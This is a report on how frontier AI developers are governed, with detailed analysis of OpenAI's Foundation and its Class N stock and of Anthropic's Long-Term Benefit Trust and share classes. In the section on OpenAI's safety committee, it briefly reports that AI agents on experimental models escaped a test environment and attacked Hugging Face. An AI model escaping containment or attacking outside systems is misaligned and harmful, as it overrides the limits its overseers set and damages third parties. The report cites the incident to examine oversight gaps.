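# Governance and organisational structure of frontier AI developers

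## What frontier AI developers are and how companies are controlled

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026 five organisations clearly fit: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies, while the other three are part of larger businesses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the same five in its estimates of how much computing power the top developers use.

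No sharp line separates frontier developers from the rest. China's best developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, are some months behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first in cyber capabilities among open-weight models (those whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run), at a level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag is short for anyone worried about dangerous abilities. The commercial gap is much wider, since China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

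Legislators wanted a threshold that companies could check for themselves, so they based it on the amount of computation used in training. Under California's 2025 law SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $500 million is a "large" frontier developer and has heavier duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold and excludes companies that only use, host or build on other people's models. Because the threshold is fixed, more models cross it each year,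 and many of them will be far from the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025, and projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

### What these companies have in common

All five spend enormous sums on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all their hardware from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory use hardware owned by their parent companies.

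Frontier developers also employ safety teams, which test models for dangerous abilities and design safeguards against them. The companies mostly sell access to their models. Customers send requests through an app or an API, an interface to the model, which stays on computers run by the developer or its cloud partner. Developers publish test results and safety rules but withhold much of how they built their models. Even in the documents that SB 53 requires them to publish, they can redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

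The most unusual feature of frontier AI developers, found mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic, is that they promise to serve humanity while taking investors' money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives Anthropic's stated purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term ...". Technology companies have made similar promises before. Google included "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 investor prospectus, but the phrase had no legal force.

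### Boards, votes and shares

Whether a promise binds a company depends heavily on who runs it, and in law that is the board of directors. Delaware's rules matter most because a majority of large US companies incorporate there. Anthropic did too, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board either manages the business or directs the people who do. In practice, it hires and fires the chief executive, sets long-term strategy and votes on the largest decisions. Stockholders, or shareholders, normally elect the directors. Whether a chief executive can overrule a safety team therefore depends partly on who can dismiss the chief executive and who chose those people.

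The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes two duties that directors owe to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves, and forbids them to break the law for profit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding, but a court will find a breach only if they fell drastically short of what a careful person in their position would do. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that a board made carefully and in good faith, with no conflict of interest among the majority of directors, even if the decision turns out badly.

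A shareholder's portion of the votes can differ from their portion of the profits. A company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, can create several classes of shares, and under the Delaware Code the charter sets out the powers and rights of each class. Suppose founders hold 10 million shares with ten votes each, and outside investors hold 90 million shares with one vote each. The founders own a tenth of the company and receive a tenth of any dividend, but they cast 100 million of the 190 million votes, about 53%, and can choose the whole board if all the shares vote together.

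A share class can carry other rights, such as electing particular directors or vetoing a sale. In an ordinary start-up, investors use these rights to protect themselves. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms typically take board seats along with preferred shares, and how a group of these firms often ends up with most of the votes. Founders can also use share classes to protect their own control. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's 2026 filing creates five classes of common stock and offers the public only one.

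US stock exchanges call a listed company a "controlled company" when one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors. The founders in the example above would meet this test if they acted as a group. A controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for pay and board nominations, so outside shareholders can lose some of the usual checks as well as being outvoted. Because many small shareholders never vote, a holder with 35% or 40% of the votes may also win every election, even though the company doesn't count as controlled under the exchanges' definition.

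### Three legal forms

Share classes determine who picks the directors, and the organisation's legal form determines what those directors are supposed to pursue.

| | Ordinary corporation | Public benefit corporation | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors must serve | Stockholders' financial interests | A balance of stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit | The organisation's stated mission |
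| Who usually picks directors | Stockholders | Stockholders | The sitting directors |
| Can investors buy shares? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Where profits may go | To stockholders or back into the business | To stockholders or back into the business | Back into the mission |

Nonprofits are the form best suited to a public mission, but they are the least suited to the business of frontier AI because they cannot sell shares to pay for compute. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) adds that accountability is also a problem, because a board that chooses its own successors answers to no voters and has no stockholders who can sue it.

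Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation, or PBC, in 2013. Until then, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, no Delaware statute let directors treat the interests of anyone but stockholders as ends in themselves. Under section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors of a PBC must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the charter. At least every two years, the company must also report to its stockholders on how well it has promoted that benefit, measured against objectives and standards that the board selects. It need not make this report public unless its charter or bylaws require it.

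The balancing duty constrains directors only weakly. Under section 365(b), a director satisfies the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The same subsection provides that directors owe no duty to the public beneficiaries themselves. Only certain stockholders may sue over a failure to balance. Unless the charter provides otherwise, such a failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the director had no conflict of interest, so the usual charter clauses that shield directors from paying damages still protect them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that little in the form would stop a company from treating the public benefit as a "mere pretext" for pursuing profit.

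### One decision under each form

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a model that would earn $200 million a month. Its safety team finds that the model gives unexpectedly good advice on growing a dangerous virus, and asks for three months to build and test safeguards. No law forbids an immediate release. Waiting would cost the developer about $600 million, and it may permanently lose some customers to a rival.

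In an ordinary corporation, the board may agree to wait if it believes that waiting serves stockholders. The board could easily argue that it does, because a disaster would bring lawsuits, new regulation and a loss of customers, which would cost far more than the $600 million cost of waiting. The business judgment rule protects the board equally whether it waits or releases the model after a careful discussion. But the directors may not order the delay for the public's sake if they conclude that it will leave stockholders worse off over every time horizon. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), directors of a conventional Delaware corporation can weigh other groups' interests only so far as doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests.

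A PBC's board may accept a permanent loss to stockholders because delaying the model's release protects people outside the company or serves the benefit in the charter. The board must weigh the $600 million, the people a misused model could harm, the users who would gain from having it sooner, and the charter purpose. The law leaves the decision almost entirely to the directors, who can still release the model tomorrow after weighing these interests.

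A nonprofit's board must value the $600 million only for what it could do for the mission. If the directors conclude that an early release would damage the mission, they must wait, even if that means losing the money. They could instead conclude that releasing the model early would serve the mission, because the income would pay for years of safety research or because a more careless rival would otherwise fill the gap. A mission as broad as "benefit humanity" could justify either decision.

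For an everyday decision like this one, an ordinary corporation and a PBC could easily do the same thing, and a court would probably leave both alone. They differ when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He argued that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. The underlying rule, which Delaware lawyers call *Revlon* after a 1986 case, is that directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders.

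In July 2026 a Delaware court held for the first time that this rule does not bind the directors of a PBC. The case, *Drakes Landing*, concerned MPower Financing, a lender to international students that was running short of cash. Two existing lenders offered a rescue that could raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%, and other stockholders sued, arguing that a committee of the board had not searched hard enough for a better deal. The court dismissed the suit under the safe harbour. As Cooley explains, the plaintiffs challenged only the search for a better price and never alleged that the committee had failed to inform itself about the other two interests. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the ruling as giving significant protection to a PBC board that is informed, disinterested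 and has a rational purpose. For a developer that fears a hostile buyer, this protection may be the most valuable thing the form provides, but it only helps directors who already want to put the mission first.

### Restraint and growth

A company's mission may require it to hold a model back, but the people who fund it expect it to grow. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing, which the company must pay even if a model is delayed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the same filing, concluded that Anthropic would slow frontier development only alongside the rest of the industry.

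The argument for that position is serious. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that if one developer waits and its competitors do not, the danger to everyone else remains, and the cautious company may lose the funding and staff that gave it influence. But a company can make the same argument whenever restraint would be expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

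Investors can also put pressure on a company's structure. Axios suggested in June 2026 that PBC status might lead some investors to value Anthropic's stock less. The same month, a scholar quoted in Fortune (2026) expected that OpenAI might ask state attorneys general to change the October 2025 agreement behind its current structure if that structure lowered the price of a share sale.

In about January 2024, The Information, a technology news outlet, found that only 4 of the 96 US-incorporated start-ups in its generative AI database were nonprofits or benefit corporations. Andrew Harper, a corporate lawyer at Sidley Austin, explained that these structures "create friction for investors". The count is nearly three years old and leaves out Google, Meta and the Chinese developers. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), xAI ended its benefit corporation status after the count, in May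 2024, but continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation for another year. Delaware made it easier to give up this status in 2020, when it dropped the requirement for a supermajority vote.

Friction has not kept the best-known developers from raising money. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had raised $141 billion as a PBC by the time of its filing. But there is little experience of how a PBC operates at that size. The PBCs that went public before Anthropic, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller, and nobody expected them to hold back their best product for the public's sake.

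The legal form therefore settles only part of what an assessor needs to know about a particular developer. The questions to ask, in order, are these:

1. Who elects and removes the directors, and who can change that arrangement?
2. Where does the money come from, and what has the company promised in return?
3. Who can delay or stop a release, and has anyone ever done it?
4. Who gets access to the models, and on what terms?
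5. What does the company disclose, and what does it keep back?
6. Who outside the company can enforce its promises?

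## Who controls OpenAI's board

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the company that makes ChatGPT. It holds roughly a quarter of the company's ordinary shares, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation has strong legal control over the company, but that control is exercised mostly by the same people it is supposed to constrain. This arrangement, OpenAI's third, dates from October 2025.

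### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI filed its founding certificate in Delaware on 8 December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders. Its articles of incorporation, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, give its charitable purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most of the work people can do. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are everyone, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

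Donations could not pay for frontier models, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Under the subsidiary's operating agreement, the duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" (quoted in Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). The subsidiary also capped each investor's return at a set multiple of the original investment. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

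An investor who put in $10 million under a cap of 100 times, for example, could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake earned $400 million, the investor kept all of it. If it earned $3 billion, the investor kept $1 billion and the nonprofit received the other $2 billion. The cap mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on an extraordinary scale, but in that case it would have made the nonprofit very rich.

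The nonprofit's board had full authority over the business, and in November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would keep a minority stake and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review in coordination with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees, legal advocates and others, argued that giving up control would threaten the nonprofit's charitable purpose.

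On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In a letter to Bonta later that month, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to do so. Page Hedley, a former employee and campaigner, told Frazier that the reversal had "little impact" on the campaigners' concerns. As Not For Private Gain explained, the 2019 agreement put the mission first, whereas a PBC's directors would by default have to balance it against stockholders' interests.

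OpenAI completed its recapitalisation, an exchange of old ownership rights for new ones, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

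In return, the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. It also lost an earlier promise that it alone would govern AGI. Delaware hired an independent financial adviser to examine the terms, but outsiders cannot easily check whether the exchange was fair. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that OpenAI had disclosed neither the details of the caps it was removing nor the number of shares the warrant could give the nonprofit.

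### Class N stock

The Foundation's power over the board comes from its Class N shares, which only it holds. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms on which California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation. It gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and the power to remove them, for as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up that stock.

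Class N stock also gives the Foundation vetoes. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, to sell the company or its material assets, or to issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval for charter changes that would single out the Class N holder for harm, and for creating new shares that vote on directors, with exceptions for Class B stock, such as shares issued in an acquisition. Investors therefore cannot give themselves the right to elect the board on their own.

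On Not For Private Gain's reading of the PBC's charter, directors can also be removed by a two-thirds vote of shareholders, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On a board of nine, they could remove three directors a year whom they think too devoted to the mission, but the Foundation would choose the replacements. The vote is also hard to win while the Foundation keeps its shares. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal with its original 26%, about 90% of all the other shares must support it.

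Dismissing the chief executive has also become harder. Bylaws from October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a trade newsletter article, reports this from an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. With eight non-employee directors, the rule requires six votes, so three directors can keep a chief executive in office. The Foundation could replace those three, but they would probably sit on the Foundation's board too.

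### If the Foundation sells its shares or OpenAI goes public

Because Class N is separate from the ordinary stock, the Foundation could sell every ordinary share it owns and still appoint the whole board. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary written with Orson Aguilar, Bracy (2026) warned prospective investors about this. After such a sale, the Foundation would have no votes to cast against the removal of a director, so the other shareholders would need two-thirds of their own votes to remove one, rather than 90%. But the sale would also remove most of the financial reason the Foundation's directors have to prefer growth to caution.

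A stock market listing would not by itself affect Class N either. Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026. Selling new shares would shrink the Foundation's economic stake, as private funding already has. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. The round reached $122 billion in March. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion, if all of that money bought new shares. If a listing then increased the number of shares by a tenth, the Foundation would own about 20% and would still appoint every director.

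The greater risk to the Foundation's control is that the terms will be changed before a listing at investors' request. The Foundation would have to consent to any amendment that reduced its Class N rights, and it must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a material one. The Foundation's board could therefore agree to give up control, but the attorney general would know beforehand. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the rights of the Foundation's safety committee will survive a listing.

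Once listed, OpenAI would probably count as a "controlled company" because the Foundation alone chooses its directors. That status would exempt it from the stock exchanges' rules on director independence. The California memorandum still requires a majority of the board, and every member of the audit, pay and nominating committees, to be independent. But the PBC's own board decides whether a director's outside interests compromise that independence.

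### What the attorneys general secured

Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the California memorandum and the matching Delaware statement. The most important is that the PBC's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. On those issues, this rule replaces the balancing duty that PBC directors normally have.

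In the earlier virus example, an ordinary PBC's board must weigh the $600 million that stockholders would lose by waiting, but OpenAI's board is not allowed to. It can still consider how $600 million would help the mission. A director who sincerely believes that AGI will go well only if OpenAI builds it first can treat almost any commercial setback as a setback for humanity.

The rule's scope is also uncertain. The memorandum classes every matter decided by the Foundation's safety committee as a safety and security issue but does not otherwise define the term. Not For Private Gain criticised the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit and mission may conflict, such as those about lobbying.

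The other main concessions are these:

- The PBC must have the same mission as the Foundation and must publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will follow. The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Because this promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, Not For Private Gain doubts that it legally binds the company.
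- The PBC must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and research access that it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what that means, the Foundation's board decides.
- Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet California's attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties.
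- The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The agreements protect the mission as it stood in October 2025, and the short form of that mission does not mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. The 2019 operating agreement had referred to "safe" AGI. Delaware's announcement still describes the mission as including safe development and distribution, so directors have good grounds for treating safety as part of the mission.

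### The Safety and Security Committee's powers on paper

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, oversees how OpenAI handles safety and security when developing and deploying models. It can require the PBC to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also calls for a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every PBC board and committee meeting as an observer and receives the information directors regularly get. In May 2026, he testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice.

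Outsiders cannot tell exactly how far these powers extend. They rest partly on a resolution the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024, and Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish that resolution and the relevant contract terms two years later. The public wording names release as something the committee can halt, but does not mention training or internal testing.

That gap matters because a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its experimental models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The committee's general power to require "mitigation measures" may be wide enough to stop a dangerous test, but an assessor would need to see the contract to be sure. It is also not publicly known whether OpenAI told the committee about earlier warning signs. The California Attorney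 General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants over the attack.

### How independent the Foundation is

When the recapitalisation closed, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review found that OpenAI had not yet done so. OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince as directors in July, but they each joined both boards.

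Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, filled the gap on 9 September. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that he attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, accepts that his appointment met the requirement, about six weeks before the deadline. The California text called for a "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which suggests that an existing director would leave the PBC's board, but none had to because OpenAI appointed a newcomer. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now also sit on the PBC's board, compared with seven of eight previously, so Kolter and Christiano can question their colleagues but cannot outvote them.

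Many directors also have business reasons to want OpenAI to do well. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors on the board before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer. Vélez leads Nubank and Vince leads BNY, which are also customers. *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. These ties make it harder to rely on the PBC board's own judgement of which directors are independent. They do not prove that anyone has voted badly, and a customer may want a safe supplier as much as a fast one.

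The Foundation has few people of its own to check what the company tells it. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any of them worked on overseeing the PBC. In September it still had no chief executive. When a lawyer in Musk's lawsuit asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC "ensures safety". The Foundation has the right to demand more staff, so a shortage would be partly its own choice.

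The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI. If its stake is worth $190 billion, a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would reduce the stake by $1.9 billion. By comparison, in March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. The stake gives it some reason for caution, since a disaster could destroy much of the stake's value. However, the Foundation also holds a warrant that pays out only if the share price multiplies, which gives it a reason to take risks. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the safety committee towards releasing models quickly.

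### The case for the structure and the case against

OpenAI argues that the PBC form lets it raise capital and attract the talent its mission requires. It also says that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance" and that the Foundation's equity stake lets its resources grow with the company. The argument about shared directors has some force, because people who attend both boards know the business well, and a separate board of part-time outsiders might learn of a problem only after the company had acted. OpenAI's critics also concede that the result is much better than the 2024 plan. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protections than the earlier proposals. But she said of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

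In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Goldblatt traces the problem to OpenAI's legal form. Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for profit-seeking companies that wanted to add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI began with a public purpose and used the form to make profit legitimate. The form lets directors balance profit against public benefit. Goldblatt argues that this freedom protects directors of an ordinary company who sacrifice some profit for the public, but at OpenAI it protects directors who sacrifice some of the mission for profit. The usual charter clauses that spare directors from paying damages then cover the decisions that most need policing. The mission is also so broad that there is no benchmark for testing whether the directors struck a fair balance.

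The mission-only rule addresses part of this critique by excluding safety and security decisions from the balancing. It does not help with pricing, lobbying or the pace of growth. Goldblatt also points to commercial pressure that builds up without triggering a formal checkpoint, which a committee that reviews releases could easily miss.

Goldblatt's test case is February 2026, when Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense. OpenAI did not visibly resist, although it had more elaborate safeguards. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the leaders' convictions rather than the companies' structures. One episode is weak evidence for that, since the two companies differed in many other ways, but it counts against the idea that OpenAI's structure is enough to make it resist.

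Goldblatt still thinks that a good structure can make failures visible, so that outsiders can respond. At OpenAI, much of that depends on the annual report on mission progress. Publishing a report every year improves on what Delaware law requires. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain checked in September. In a useful report, OpenAI would define "safety and security", state when and why the committee had stepped in, and disclose how many staff work for it. OpenAI would also name the directors whom the PBC considers independent and explain how the Foundation's powers would survive a listing. An assessor would learn very little about who controls the company from a report that focused on the Foundation's grants.

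## Who controls Anthropic's board

A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic chooses four of the company's seven directors, and Anthropic's co-founders in effect choose the other three. Anthropic's employees can make the final decision on one of the trust's four seats. People who bought shares in the company's stock market listing do not choose any directors. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints all of OpenAI's directors, whereas Anthropic splits that power between groups that may disagree, so the outcome of a dispute depends on which body votes on it.

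Anthropic completed the listing on 20 November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The trust was set up three years earlier, and the company rewrote some of the rules around it for the listing.

### The trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but its founders wanted a firmer commitment. They expected AI to become immensely powerful and saw few laws constraining the companies that build it. They also believed a company can lead on safety only if it leads commercially, so investors had to be able to profit. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, explain this reasoning in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

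The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. Its trustees must pursue the same purpose as in Anthropic's charter, whereas the trustees of an ordinary trust hold property for particular beneficiaries. The design gave five trustees a special class of stock, Class T, with the power to elect directors. They would elect one of the five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones.

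The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the company's shares. Notice is weaker than a veto, because trustees who object still have to act through the directors they elect. A separate agreement lets the trustees request information and resources from the company. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

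A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise over time. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe against the trustees. The company can also enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of stockholders that have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention nobody who could do so on behalf of the public.

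The last stage came in 2026, by which time the board had seven seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had the right to elect four directors since February. Anthropic announced on 14 April, in a statement quoted by the business ethics professor Kingston, that the trust's appointees had become a majority. The majority lasted about a month, until Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May. The trust had not replaced him by late October.

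### Five classes of shares

Two of Anthropic's five classes of common stock have only one share each, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its prospectus.

The trust holds the **Class T** stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the authorised directors. The stock has no vote on other stockholder matters, no claim on profits and no expiry date.

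**Class F** belongs to a company owned by seven co-founders: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. Class F has no claim on profits, but each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, as Lichtenberg reported, or between 1% and 2% of the company. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote.

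The public buys Class A shares. Each share has one vote, but together they never have more than 49.9% of the vote. An investor who had bought every share in the offering, for about $94 billion, could not have elected any director unless the founders deadlocked.

**Class N** shares have the same economic rights as Class A shares but normally carry no vote. Their holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and a share generally becomes Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it. A charitable fund that Anthropic set up also holds 846.8 million Class N shares, or about 5% of the company.

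**Class E** goes to employees other than the co-founders. It has no economic rights and votes only on certain limited matters.

### The seven seats

The table shows the board in late October 2026, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises a TechCrunch article. The "before" column is based on loops, who inferred by elimination that the trust had chosen Liddell.

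| Director | Background | Who filled the seat before the listing | Who fills it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Common stockholders | General vote, led by the founders |
| Daniela Amodei | President, co-founder and chair of the board | Common stockholders | General vote, led by the founders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Preferred stockholders | General vote, led by the founders |
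| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The trust | The trust |
| Vacant | Held by Jay Kreps until May 2026 | The trust | The trust |

The outside investors lost one board seat when Anthropic listed. Preferred stockholders, mostly the funds that backed Anthropic while it was private, used to elect Razavi, but the founders now decide, with their 50.1%, whether she stays.

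### When the founders and the trust disagree

The Class F voting right lets the founders decide stockholder votes on their own. For example, if public shareholders propose that Anthropic publish more about its safety tests, the founders can pass or defeat the proposal.

The trust's Class T rights give it four of the board's seven seats, but it can use that majority only indirectly. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing explicitly denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The directors it selects owe their duties to the company and can ignore the trustees' advice. If they do, the trust's remedy is to replace them.

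Suppose that, in the earlier virus example, Dario Amodei wants to release the model immediately and the trustees want to wait three months. The trustees cannot order a delay, so they would have to persuade their four directors to bring the question to the board and outvote the other three. Replacing a reluctant director takes time, and the company could release the model in the meantime. The question might not even reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no "explicit mandate" in the prospectus for such decisions to go there.

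If a simple majority of the board is enough to dismiss the chief executive, the trust's four directors could remove Dario Amodei from that job, but he would remain a director for as long as the founders wanted him to.

Under Delaware law, a merger or a change to the charter generally requires the board's approval and then a stockholder vote. The trust's directors could block board approval and the founders could block the stockholder vote, so neither group can sell Anthropic or abandon its public benefit status without the other. This mutual veto may protect the mission better than either group could alone.

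### When the nominating committee refuses the trust's choice

One of the trust's four directors is the "designated" director. If the trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval. If it does, Anthropic's employees vote, and their decision prevails. This is an exception to the trust's general right to elect and remove its directors, and it appears to be new. The charter that loops described in early October let the trust fill all four seats.

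The exception matters more for removals than for appointments. If the employees reject a nominee, the founders cannot install their own candidate, and the trust would presumably have to propose someone else. But suppose the designated director starts siding with the founders and the trust wants to remove that person. If the committee objects and the employees agree, the director stays. The founders' side would then have four votes and the trust's three.

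Mowshowitz therefore concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They also need the support of the nominating committee, on which the founders are represented. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, exempt from the usual independence rules. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

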